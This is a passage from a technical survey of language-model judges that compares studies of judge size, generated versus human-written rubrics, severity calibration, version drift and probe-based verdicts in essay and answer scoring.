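Changing how verdicts are combined can reduce contradictions more than using a larger judge. Suppose a judge gives answer A 70% and answer B 30% in one order, then A 45% and B 55% when the order is swapped. The two verdicts conflict if they are recorded separately, so the result is a tie. Wang, Song and colleagues instead add each answer's probabilities from both orders, so A wins by 1.15 to 0.85. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself in 8.5% of the sets of five, compared with 15.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model without it.

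## Do larger judges give more valid scores?

Up to about 30 billion parameters, larger judges usually match human ratings and known correct answers better. Above that size the gains are small and come mostly on questions where the judge has to work out the correct answer itself. In a large test on student essays, the most expensive judges were about as accurate as the cheap ones.

### Accuracy from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters

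*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of model sizes, with 21 open-weight judges. Each judge picked the better of two responses to the same query. The pairs came from 17 public data sets, whose labels reflect people's preferences, other models' preferences or a benchmark's own criteria. The table shows how often the judges picked the response labelled as better on 11,765 test pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and unreadable verdicts counted as errors.

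| Total parameters | Judges | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 billion | 5 | 47.9% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 to 100 billion | 9 | 64.5% | 68.3% | 71.6% |
| 100 billion to 1 trillion | 5 | 66.9% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| Above 1 trillion | 2 | 69.8% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Kimi K3, the largest judge at 2.8 trillion parameters, was also the most accurate. But Gemma 4 31B came within 1.1 points of it, and three judges with 27 to 31 billion parameters beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.7 trillion.

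Seven of the judges belong to the Qwen3.5 family, so their training probably differs less. Two of these are mixtures of experts, so the table orders the seven by the number of parameters they use for each token:

| Qwen3.5 judge | Parameters used per token | All pairs | JudgeBench | PPE Best-of-K | Arena | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 47.9% | 48.1% | 50.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
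| 2B | 2 billion | 59.3% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| 4B | 4 billion | 63.8% | 81.2% | 67.0% | 63.6% | 54.1% |
| 9B | 9 billion | 66.7% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| 122B | 10 billion | 69.0% | 88.3% | 76.7% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| 397B | 17 billion | 69.1% | 85.7% | 75.8% | 61.7% | 58.8% |
| 27B | 27 billion | 70.8% | 88.3% | 74.3% | 65.1% | 58.9% |

Overall accuracy rises at every step in this order, though the last few gains are small. The 27B judge's lead is also a little suspect, because the team had used that model to screen the pairs. The pattern doesn't hold across model families. Gemma 4 26B uses about 4 billion parameters per token but scored 69.2%, level with the 397B Qwen judge.

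The two smallest judges had a severe position bias. When Cao and colleagues asked which response had more of a single quality, such as clarity, the 0.8B and 2B models chose the second response about 80% of the time, even after the two responses swapped places. The team excluded both models from its main analysis of these comparisons but kept them in the accuracy figures. For the overall verdicts, each judge was given the responses in only one order, so position bias may have pulled the small models' accuracy towards 50%.

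### When the judge has to work out the answer

The last four columns of the Qwen table cover two kinds of task. JudgeBench and PPE Best-of-K contain many pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong, while Arena and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. From Qwen3.5 9B to Kimi K3, accuracy rises by 13 points on JudgeBench (to 93.5%) and 7 on PPE Best-of-K, but by only 3 on Arena and 1 on SHP.

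A judge comparing two long solutions to a mathematics problem has to solve the problem itself or find the faulty step. Otherwise, it has to go by how convincing each solution looks. A larger model can solve more problems, so it should also grade more solutions correctly. This fits the results of Norman and colleagues, whose judges differed far more on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Cao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of task overlap, because people also prefer correct answers. The scores in the JudgeBench column are also imprecise, because they come from 154 test pairs. The 2.6-point gap between the 122B and 397B judges is a difference of four pairs.

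Size also only loosely predicts whether a model can solve a problem. Qwen3.5 4B scored 81.2% on JudgeBench, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 71.4% and the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 66.9%. Differences in how much the models reason before giving a verdict may explain part of these gaps.

Tiwari found the same thing with two small local judges of almost equal size. On 60 mathematics answers, Qwen2.5 7B's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with people's, and Llama 3 8B's had a correlation of 0.03. On writing, both correlations were weak, at 0.13 and 0.16. Both judges nearly always repeated their scores, so a developer could not have told from repeatability which one could mark mathematics. Their scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with people's, so a developer who used one judge to check the other would have been too confident in both.

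### When the answer is a matter of taste

Readers differ in whether they prefer short or detailed replies. A larger model may be better at identifying which reply has more detail, but that doesn't determine how much detail should count.

Cao and colleagues tried to separate these two steps. Every judge compared the responses on 87 qualities, one at a time and in both orders. Software then looked for weights that would predict the judge's overall choice between responses A and B:

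P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is 1 if the judge finds more of a quality in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of one quality, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability.

Judges differed a lot in how they weighted the qualities. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Judges differed less when comparing single qualities. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of these comparisons. That figure excludes the two smallest judges and counts only comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. With a single reading in one order, agreement was 70%.

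The judges also agreed least on some of the qualities that matter most. When any of the 21 judges disagreed on the winner, they agreed on which response was more harmful in 91.5% of cases, but on which had the more correct final answer in only 66%. So differences in taste explain many of the disagreements, but not all.

The team then kept each judge's 87 comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels of each data set. On SHP, fitting to 3,000 labelled pairs raised Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy from 54.1% to 66.0%, 6 points above Kimi K3's accuracy with its own verdicts. Learning this group's preferences therefore improved accuracy more than using a judge with several hundred times as many parameters. New weights also raised Kimi K3's accuracy, to 68.9%.

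The same treatment lowered results on JudgeBench, from 93.5% to 80.5% for Kimi K3 and from 81.2% to 66.2% for Qwen3.5 4B. The training set had only 463 pairs for 87 weights, which may account for some of the loss. A weighted sum of qualities such as clarity and rigour is also a poor substitute for working out the answer.

Standards of taste can even contradict each other. Picking the longer response matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, which other models labelled, but only 27% of those in PPE Best-of-K. No single judge can match the labels in both sets well unless someone tells it which standard to apply.

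### When the prompt contains the correct answer

A judge that receives a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem. It only has to decide whether two texts say the same thing. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges this way on 1,994 answers, which three people had also graded. The people agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801. The table shows the average kappa between judge and person for five model families:

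| Family | Smaller | Medium | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560 | 12B: 0.686 | 27B: 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | 70B: 0.798 | 405B: 0.790 |
| gpt-oss | 20B: 0.765 | | 120B: 0.756 |
| Llama 4 | Scout, 109B: 0.768 | | Maverick, 400B: 0.712 |

Han and colleagues conclude that training and architecture matter more than the number of parameters. Their results support this for large models. The 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.774, compared with 0.728 for GPT-4o and 0.720 for GPT-5-chat.

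Size matters more among small models. In the Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, kappa rises steeply with size. Half of the 54 judges reached the benchmark's top tier, and none of those had 8 billion parameters or fewer. To reach that tier, a judge must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score and agree with people about as much as people agree with one another. The best small model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, came close with a kappa of 0.749, so the size boundary isn't sharp.

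A reference answer can partly make up for a cheaper judge's weaknesses. Yeadon and colleagues found that a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, marked physics answers more accurately when the prompt contained the solution.

### GPT-4o against GPT-4o-mini

Interviews are harder to judge against a reference answer. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of 21 medical students in Germany who had each questioned four fictional patients. Two raters with medical expertise scored the students from 1 to 5 on eight items, such as whether they asked their questions in a logical order.

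GPT-4o represented large models and GPT-4o-mini small ones. Each ran at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, with either a plain prompt or one that told it to act as a medical expert. Each model rated the students twice in each of these four configurations.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ICC between the model's own configurations | 0.60 to 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| ICC with the human raters | below 0.20 | 0.41 to 0.57 |
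| Average score (people: 3.19) | 3.5 to 3.9 | 3.3 to 3.4 |

Both models were fairly repeatable. The ICC between the two ratings was about 0.76 to 0.87 for most configurations, but lower for GPT-4o-mini at the high temperature with the expert prompt. Only GPT-4o agreed with people to a useful degree, about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.45).

Some of GPT-4o-mini's poor agreement may come from leniency, which lowers an absolute-agreement ICC. With the plain prompt, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7 made it more lenient, adding 0.26 points to its average score but less than 0.01 to GPT-4o's. The expert prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by a similar amount and worsened their match with the human experts.

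The gap between the two models is large, but with only one model of each size, we can't tell whether size or some other difference in training caused it. The sample of 21 students is also small. In the benchmark by Han and colleagues, the same two models performed almost equally well, with a kappa of 0.728 for GPT-4o and 0.709 for GPT-4o-mini. The reference answer may have narrowed the gap.

### Twelve judges on the same essays

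Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the methods that exam boards use to check human markers to language-model judges. He fixed his hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies worth 1,000 points in total. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection of essays each marked by two trained raters. Each judge scored each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7.

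In the table of ENEM results, the shift is the judge's average score minus the human average, which measures severity. The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score. The last column shows how large the error would be without the shift, calculated by subtracting the squared shift from the squared error and taking the square root.

| Judge model | Price tier | Shift | Correlation with people | Error | Error without the shift |
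|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | premium | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | premium | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | middle | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | middle | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | middle | −101 | 0.51 | 186 | 156 |
| Nova Pro | middle | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 155 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | cheap | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
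| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cheap | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | cheap | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | cheap | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Qwen3-32B | cheap | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Nova Lite | cheap | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |

All twelve correlations fall between 0.47 and 0.56. The two premium judges have the highest correlations, but they lead Llama 4 Maverick by only 0.02 to 0.03. Their scores were much further from the human scores than Maverick's were because they marked harshly, which shifted their scores down. Without the shift, 11 of the 12 judges have errors between 153 and 163, and the premium judges are in the middle of that range. Price is again only a rough stand-in for size.

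The judges also had to return only scores, with a limit of 100 tokens, so this experiment could not show whether premium models gain more than cheap ones from reasoning first.

### What a noisy reference hides

The human scores may be too rough to show which judge is better. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the data set has only one set of scores for each essay. If the human scores contain random error, even a perfect judge can't match them fully:

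observed correlation = correlation with error-free scores × √(reliability of the human scores)

If the reliability of the ENEM scores were 0.49, each judge's observed correlation would be its true correlation multiplied by 0.7, the square root of 0.49. A judge with a true correlation of 0.80 would have an observed correlation of 0.56, and one with 0.70 would have 0.49. The interval from 0.49 to 0.56 covers most of the twelve judges' range. The actual reliability is unknown because no essay has a second human mark.

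ASAP includes marks from two trained raters. On each of the four essay sets, the best judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.51 and 0.69 with the first rater's marks, while the correlation between the two raters was between 0.62 and 0.77. On one set, the best judge correlated more strongly with the first rater than the second rater did.

Sunkavalli also compared the judges' errors with the usual difference between the two raters. The best judge on one set, the inexpensive Qwen3-32B, had smaller errors than this difference, but every judge had larger errors on the other three sets. He therefore considers his hypothesis that judges reach human accuracy unsupported.

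### Severity is the largest difference between judges

On the same ENEM essays, the most lenient judge scored an average of 219 points higher than the harshest. On ASAP, the gap was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters when measured by the standard deviation of severity, which is a fairer comparison.

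A judge's harshness also depends on how the rubric is worded. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. Rewording the English rubric changed the order more, with a correlation of 0.56.

Because every judge scored every essay three times, the variance of the ENEM scores splits into separate sources:

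| Source of variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Some essays get higher scores than others from all judges |
| Judge | 16.7% | Some judges are harsher than others |
| Judge and essay together | 14.3% | Judges disagree about particular essays |
| Rerun | 7.8% | The same judge changes its score |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | Some topics get higher scores |
| Judge and topic together | 1.0% | Judges disagree about particular topics |

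Averaging repeated runs reduces only the 7.8%. Nine of the twelve judges needed just one run to reach a repeatability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. The repeatability formula has the same form as Yin and colleagues' ρ. It doesn't include severity, so Sonnet 4.6 easily reaches 0.80 even though it scores essays 189 points too low.

Much of the rerun variance came from sampling. Sunkavalli repeated part of the experiment at temperature zero, which removed 38% to 100% of the rerun variance, depending on the judge. Average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so greedy decoding would have made these judges more consistent but barely changed how harshly they scored.

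### New versions mark differently

A new version of a model can change its severity more than a different temperature does. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of model | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

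All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They did not all go in the same direction, even within the Sonnet line. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its scores would fall by 133 points even if the students' writing had not changed. All the judges ran on Amazon's cloud platform, so changes in the software that served them may have contributed.

Agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, also changed in four of the five pairs. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that agreement would stay the same and such shifts would therefore go unnoticed. A developer who tracks agreement would often see that something had changed, but not whether the scores had risen or fallen.

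The study has no English results for Sonnet 4 because the platform blocked access to the model after it had scored the Portuguese essays.

### What calibration can repair

Severity is the easiest of these errors to correct. A developer has people score a small set of essays, compares their average with the judge's, and adds the difference to every later score. Sunkavalli tested this after the main study, so it was not part of the pre-registered plan. The table shows the average error of the judges on essays that he had kept out of the calibration:

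| Calibration | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant correction from 10 essays | 167 |
| Constant correction from 30 essays | 162 |
| Constant correction from 100 essays | 160 |
| Linear correction from 100 essays | 154 |
| Matching percentiles from 100 essays | 178 |

Ten essays gave most of the benefit. The linear method, which also rescales the scores, did slightly better than a constant correction, but the difference could be chance. Matching each percentile of the judge's scores to the same percentile of the human scores did worse because it overfit the 100 essays.

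A constant correction doesn't change a judge's correlation with human scores, but it does change which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite a passing human score. After calibration on 100 essays, this fell to 10%, but it now passed another 16% despite a failing human score, so more than a quarter of the results still disagreed with the human ones.

Applying one correction to all essays also works only if a judge is equally harsh on good and bad writing. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human mark on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Random error in the human scores produces the same pattern, because many of the essays with the highest marks were marked too high by chance. To rule this out on ASAP, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the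 other rater's. Judges were still more lenient on weak essays than on strong ones in two of the four sets. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth.

The same human-scored essays can help with version changes. Calibrating Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays almost entirely removed the false 133-point drop. A developer can detect a change by having the old and new versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change between the Opus versions took about 100.

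### One impression, five sub-scores

The ENEM judges gave all five competency scores in a single reply, and a good overall impression of an essay can raise all five. Exam researchers call this the halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation left between the sub-scores after a statistical model has accounted for essay quality and judge severity.

His pre-registered comparison suggested that judges show at least as much halo as trained people, but the two groups scored essays in different languages, Portuguese and English. When he compared judges and people on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. He considers it an open question whether judges show more halo than people.

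Asking for each competency score in a separate call reduced the effect. The median correlation among the six cheap judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, but each essay required five calls instead of one.

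## What a generated rubric does to the judgment

A generated rubric can make a judge model more or less accurate, depending largely on what the generator is given when it writes the criteria. Human-written rubrics still do far better on hard comparisons. A good rubric narrows the gap between cheap and expensive judges but doesn't close it.

### How a generator writes a rubric

A rubric generator may receive a few sample answers along with the question and sometimes a reference answer. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), the generator receives a pair of answers, is told which one people preferred, and writes criteria that could explain the preference. Software then discards rubrics whose scores don't reproduce that preference.

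Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the judgment. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A holistic rubric yields one overall score, an analytic rubric yields a score for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions, as in the bread example.

A rubric can be written for a whole task or for each question. G-EVAL uses one for the whole task. According to *RubriX* (2026), the developer names the qualities to score, and a model expands them into evaluation steps. The judge then follows the same steps for every summary or chatbot reply.

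Rubrics as Rewards, a training method that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, takes the second approach. Each question has its own list of weighted criteria, and the scores serve as rewards for training another model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports between 6 and 11 criteria per question in a sample of 1,500 science questions from Rubrics as Rewards.

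Separate rubrics for each question help most when the questions call for different things. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a general rubric defined by people predicted readers' preferences between long research reports barely better than chance, while rubrics generated for each query did much better. But in *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (2024), where GPT-4 Turbo scored every answer on the same criterion, factual correctness, separate rubrics made the scores noisier than a shared rubric did.

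### How the marks become a score

With yes-or-no criteria, the usual score is a weighted fraction:

S = Σ_i w_i f_i / Σ_i w_i

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, and f_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The bread answer met criteria worth 3, 3 and 2 points out of 10, so its score was 0.8.

Many generators also write criteria for mistakes, with negative weights. Suppose the bread rubric has a fifth criterion, "says that baking powder makes the dough rise", with a weight of −5. One way to score it is to add up all the points, including the negative ones, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Another is to change the criterion to "avoids saying that baking powder makes the dough rise", worth +5, and use the formula above. Xie and colleagues use this second method with the science rubrics.

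| Answer | Points divided by positive weights | Mistake turned into something to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The yeast answer | 8/10 = 0.80 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| "I don't know" | 2/10 = 0.20 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| "Baking powder makes it rise" | −3/10 = −0.30 | 2/15 = 0.13 |

The two methods always rank answers to the same question in the same order. But the second gives "I don't know" almost half the points, because the reply is short and contains no mistake. The choice of method therefore matters when a score must reach a pass mark, or when a developer averages scores across questions with different numbers of negative criteria.

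A weighted fraction also lets minor criteria make up for a major failure. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge identified the quarterback in one answer as invented, but chose that answer because it met four of the five criteria.

### Human against generated rubrics

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers with a human preference for each pair. The team picked pairs that tend to mislead judges, such as those in which the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long or has neater formatting. Experts wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Each judge then compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric:

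| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

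The "27%" gap reported in the paper is in percentage points. The relative gain is between 37% and 57%. The paper also lists a gain of 27.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, but the accuracy figures it reports differ by 28.3 points.

The judges' own rubrics still helped every judge, by 19 points for DeepSeek and by 2 to 7 for the others. These gains may be smaller on ordinary pairs. Two of the judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the selection favoured pairs with misleading surface features. A checklist of what the user asked for directs the judge away from length and formatting, which is especially useful on such pairs.

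Generated rubrics often left out what mattered most in an answer. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. On safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right at most 29% of the time with generated rubrics and about 90% with human ones, which specified when a refusal was the right answer.

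Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared the criteria from five generation methods with the human rubrics. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubrics. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a sensible criterion can be missing from a short human list. But sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria.

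Results from other comparisons are more mixed. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained with human-written rubrics did better on most benchmarks than models trained with generated ones. But in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), rubrics from an automated method won 70% of their comparisons with other rubrics, while rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40% and human-written rubrics won 28%. Those questions concerned scientific literature, where a single expert may not remember everything a good answer should cover.

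### When a generated rubric lowers accuracy

Generated rubrics did real harm in an experiment by Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. GPT-4o's accuracy on 350 JudgeBench pairs fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the question alone. The table also includes PPE, a set of 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers:

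| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From the question and eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

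A rubric written from the question alone can list a correct result and clear steps as criteria without including the correct result itself. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem may then get the same score even though only one is right. If such ties counted as errors, they would help explain how the accuracy could fall below 50%. On *RubricBench*, many of the misleading answers ignored part of the instructions, a flaw that a generator can catch without solving anything.

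Giving the generator sample answers removed most of the harm, but the judge was more accurate than with no rubric in only one of the four columns, GPT-4o on JudgeBench. That gain needs some caution because half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and the generator could copy correct results from them into the rubric.

The judge did better with refined rubrics than with no rubric in all four columns. To refine a rubric, the software finds criteria that more than two of the eight sample answers meet, and the generator splits each into narrower ones. The software then removes duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answer over a strong model's. A typical rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20.

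The adjusted weights address a problem with long rubrics, which is that two criteria may ask nearly the same thing and count it twice. Shen and colleagues show that the judge's chance of error has an upper limit that falls as this ratio rises:

Ξ = (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here w contains the weights, μ measures how well each criterion separates better answers from worse ones, and Σ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and overlap. If three criteria each have μ = 0.5 and an error variance of 1, and the first two always have the same errors, equal weights give a ratio of 1.5²/5, or 0.45. Halving the weights of the two duplicates raises it to 1²/2, or 0.50. The software can estimate the overlap from unlabelled answers, so it can adjust the weights without human preferences.

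### Rubrics that work for one model only

A rubric generator and a judge may interpret the same words differently. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), language models wrote their own evaluation criteria and then applied them. Each model applied criteria consistently, but the models were not consistent with one another. GPT-4o agreed with other models more than Llama did.

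When the same model writes and applies a rubric, consistent scores are weak evidence of validity, because the generator and the judge have the same gaps in knowledge. *Learning to judge* also found that scoring became less reliable on factual and knowledge-heavy tasks, where those gaps matter most. A developer who uses one company's model to write rubrics and another's to apply them therefore needs to test the two together, even if each model works well with its own rubrics.

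### Training a small rubric generator

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to write rubrics. The models first imitated about 207,000 example rubrics. They then practised on questions without any human labels, in four steps:

1. The generator writes eight rubrics for one question.
2. A fixed language model writes one answer to fit each rubric.
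3. A judge scores every answer under every rubric.
4. A rubric earns a high reward if its answer also does well under the other rubrics.

For the bread question, a rubric that mentions only yeast would lead to an answer about yeast alone. That answer would lose points under rubrics that cover carbon dioxide and gluten, so the narrow rubric would earn a low reward. Other, smaller rewards encourage criteria that distinguish between answers and don't repeat one another.

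To test the generators, the team took 700 questions with expert-written rubrics in healthcare, finance, law and research. Eight models answered each question, and Qwen3.5-27B marked the answers at temperature zero. The table gives the rank correlation between the order of the answers under the generated rubric and their order under the expert one:

| Generator | Before training | After imitation | After practice |
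|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric 4B | 0.151 | 0.286 | 0.427 |
| GenRubric 8B | 0.169 | 0.324 | 0.452 |
| GenRubric 14B | 0.160 | 0.383 | 0.457 |

Training mattered much more than size. The 4-billion-parameter generator came close to GPT-5.2 (0.434) and beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.406) and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 (0.289), none of which was trained specifically for this task. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters added only 0.005.

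The length of the rubrics may account for part of the improvement. The trained generators' rubrics were about 1,200 tokens or longer, compared with about 650 for GPT-5.2 and 210 for the large Qwen3.5. A longer rubric has more criteria and so produces fewer tied scores. Chen, Li and colleagues didn't compare rubrics of equal length.

All eight rubrics in the practice stage come from the same model, so if none of them covers when to refuse a dangerous request, the reward doesn't penalise the omission. A correlation of 0.457 with the experts also leaves plenty of disagreement. Among the three best answers to each question, the 8B generator's correlation was only 0.209, though correlations usually fall when answers are close in quality.

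### Can a good checklist replace a large judge?

A checklist breaks a hard judgment into easier ones, so it might help a small judge do as well as a large one. In *RubricBench*, GPT-4o-mini was right 73.4% of the time with human rubrics, while Gemini 3 Pro was right 60.4% of the time with its own. But every other judge also improved with the human rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini remained 9 to 12 points behind them.

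Xie and colleagues tested much smaller judges, four Qwen3 models, on identical criteria, using GPT-4o's marks as the reference. They used two sets of rubrics, one with a fixed format of six criteria and one from the Rubrics as Rewards science questions. They took each verdict either from the model's written yes or no or from a probe on its internal activations. For the science questions, they used macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally even if one is much more common.

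| Judge model | Fixed format: written verdict | Fixed format: probe | Science: written verdict | Science: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.864 |

When judges wrote out their verdicts, a clear checklist did not make up for a small model. The 8-billion-parameter model did well on the fixed format but scored only 0.609 on the science questions. Some of the smallest models' errors may be formatting errors, because unreadable verdicts counted as invalid.

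The probes nearly removed the effect of model size, but they were trained on GPT-4o's marks, so a large judge was still needed once, to label the training data. For the probe that Xie and colleagues later used as a source of rewards, labeling 500 answers cost about $2.43. GPT-4o's marks also have limits as a reference, since the team's own audit of the fixed-format set agreed with them on 90.9% of the weighted criteria.

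Training with rewards from the 1.7-billion-parameter probe raised a model's science score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with written verdicts from the larger Qwen3-8B gave 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The 8-billion-parameter probe was more accurate on fixed answers, but training with it gave only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same high reward, which left the model with little to learn from.

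Another way to use a small judge is to write rubrics that suit it. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, the rubric generator earns a reward when its criteria lead a fixed judge to rank two answers correctly. This gave a useful training signal even with a judge of 0.6 billion parameters. The result supports tailoring rubrics to one judge, but doesn't show that any well-written rubric would work with that judge.

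A small judge may also fail to apply the criterion it reads. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B medical criteria written by clinicians, each with one answer meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the two answers different verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the team reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the test answers and reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, but these rates are still very low for a judge that is supposed to read both the criterion and the answer.

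Price matters less among stronger judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares several judges given the same criteria on nine sets of human-marked texts. Two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are classifiers that return only probabilities for the permitted answers. Each was significantly less accurate than the low-priced language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers.

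Cheap and expensive judges also made many of the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the low-priced language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending uncertain cases to the companies' more expensive models raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, all three low-priced language models were less accurate than always giving the same rating, which would have been right 60% of the time.

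### Yes-or-no criteria and repeatability

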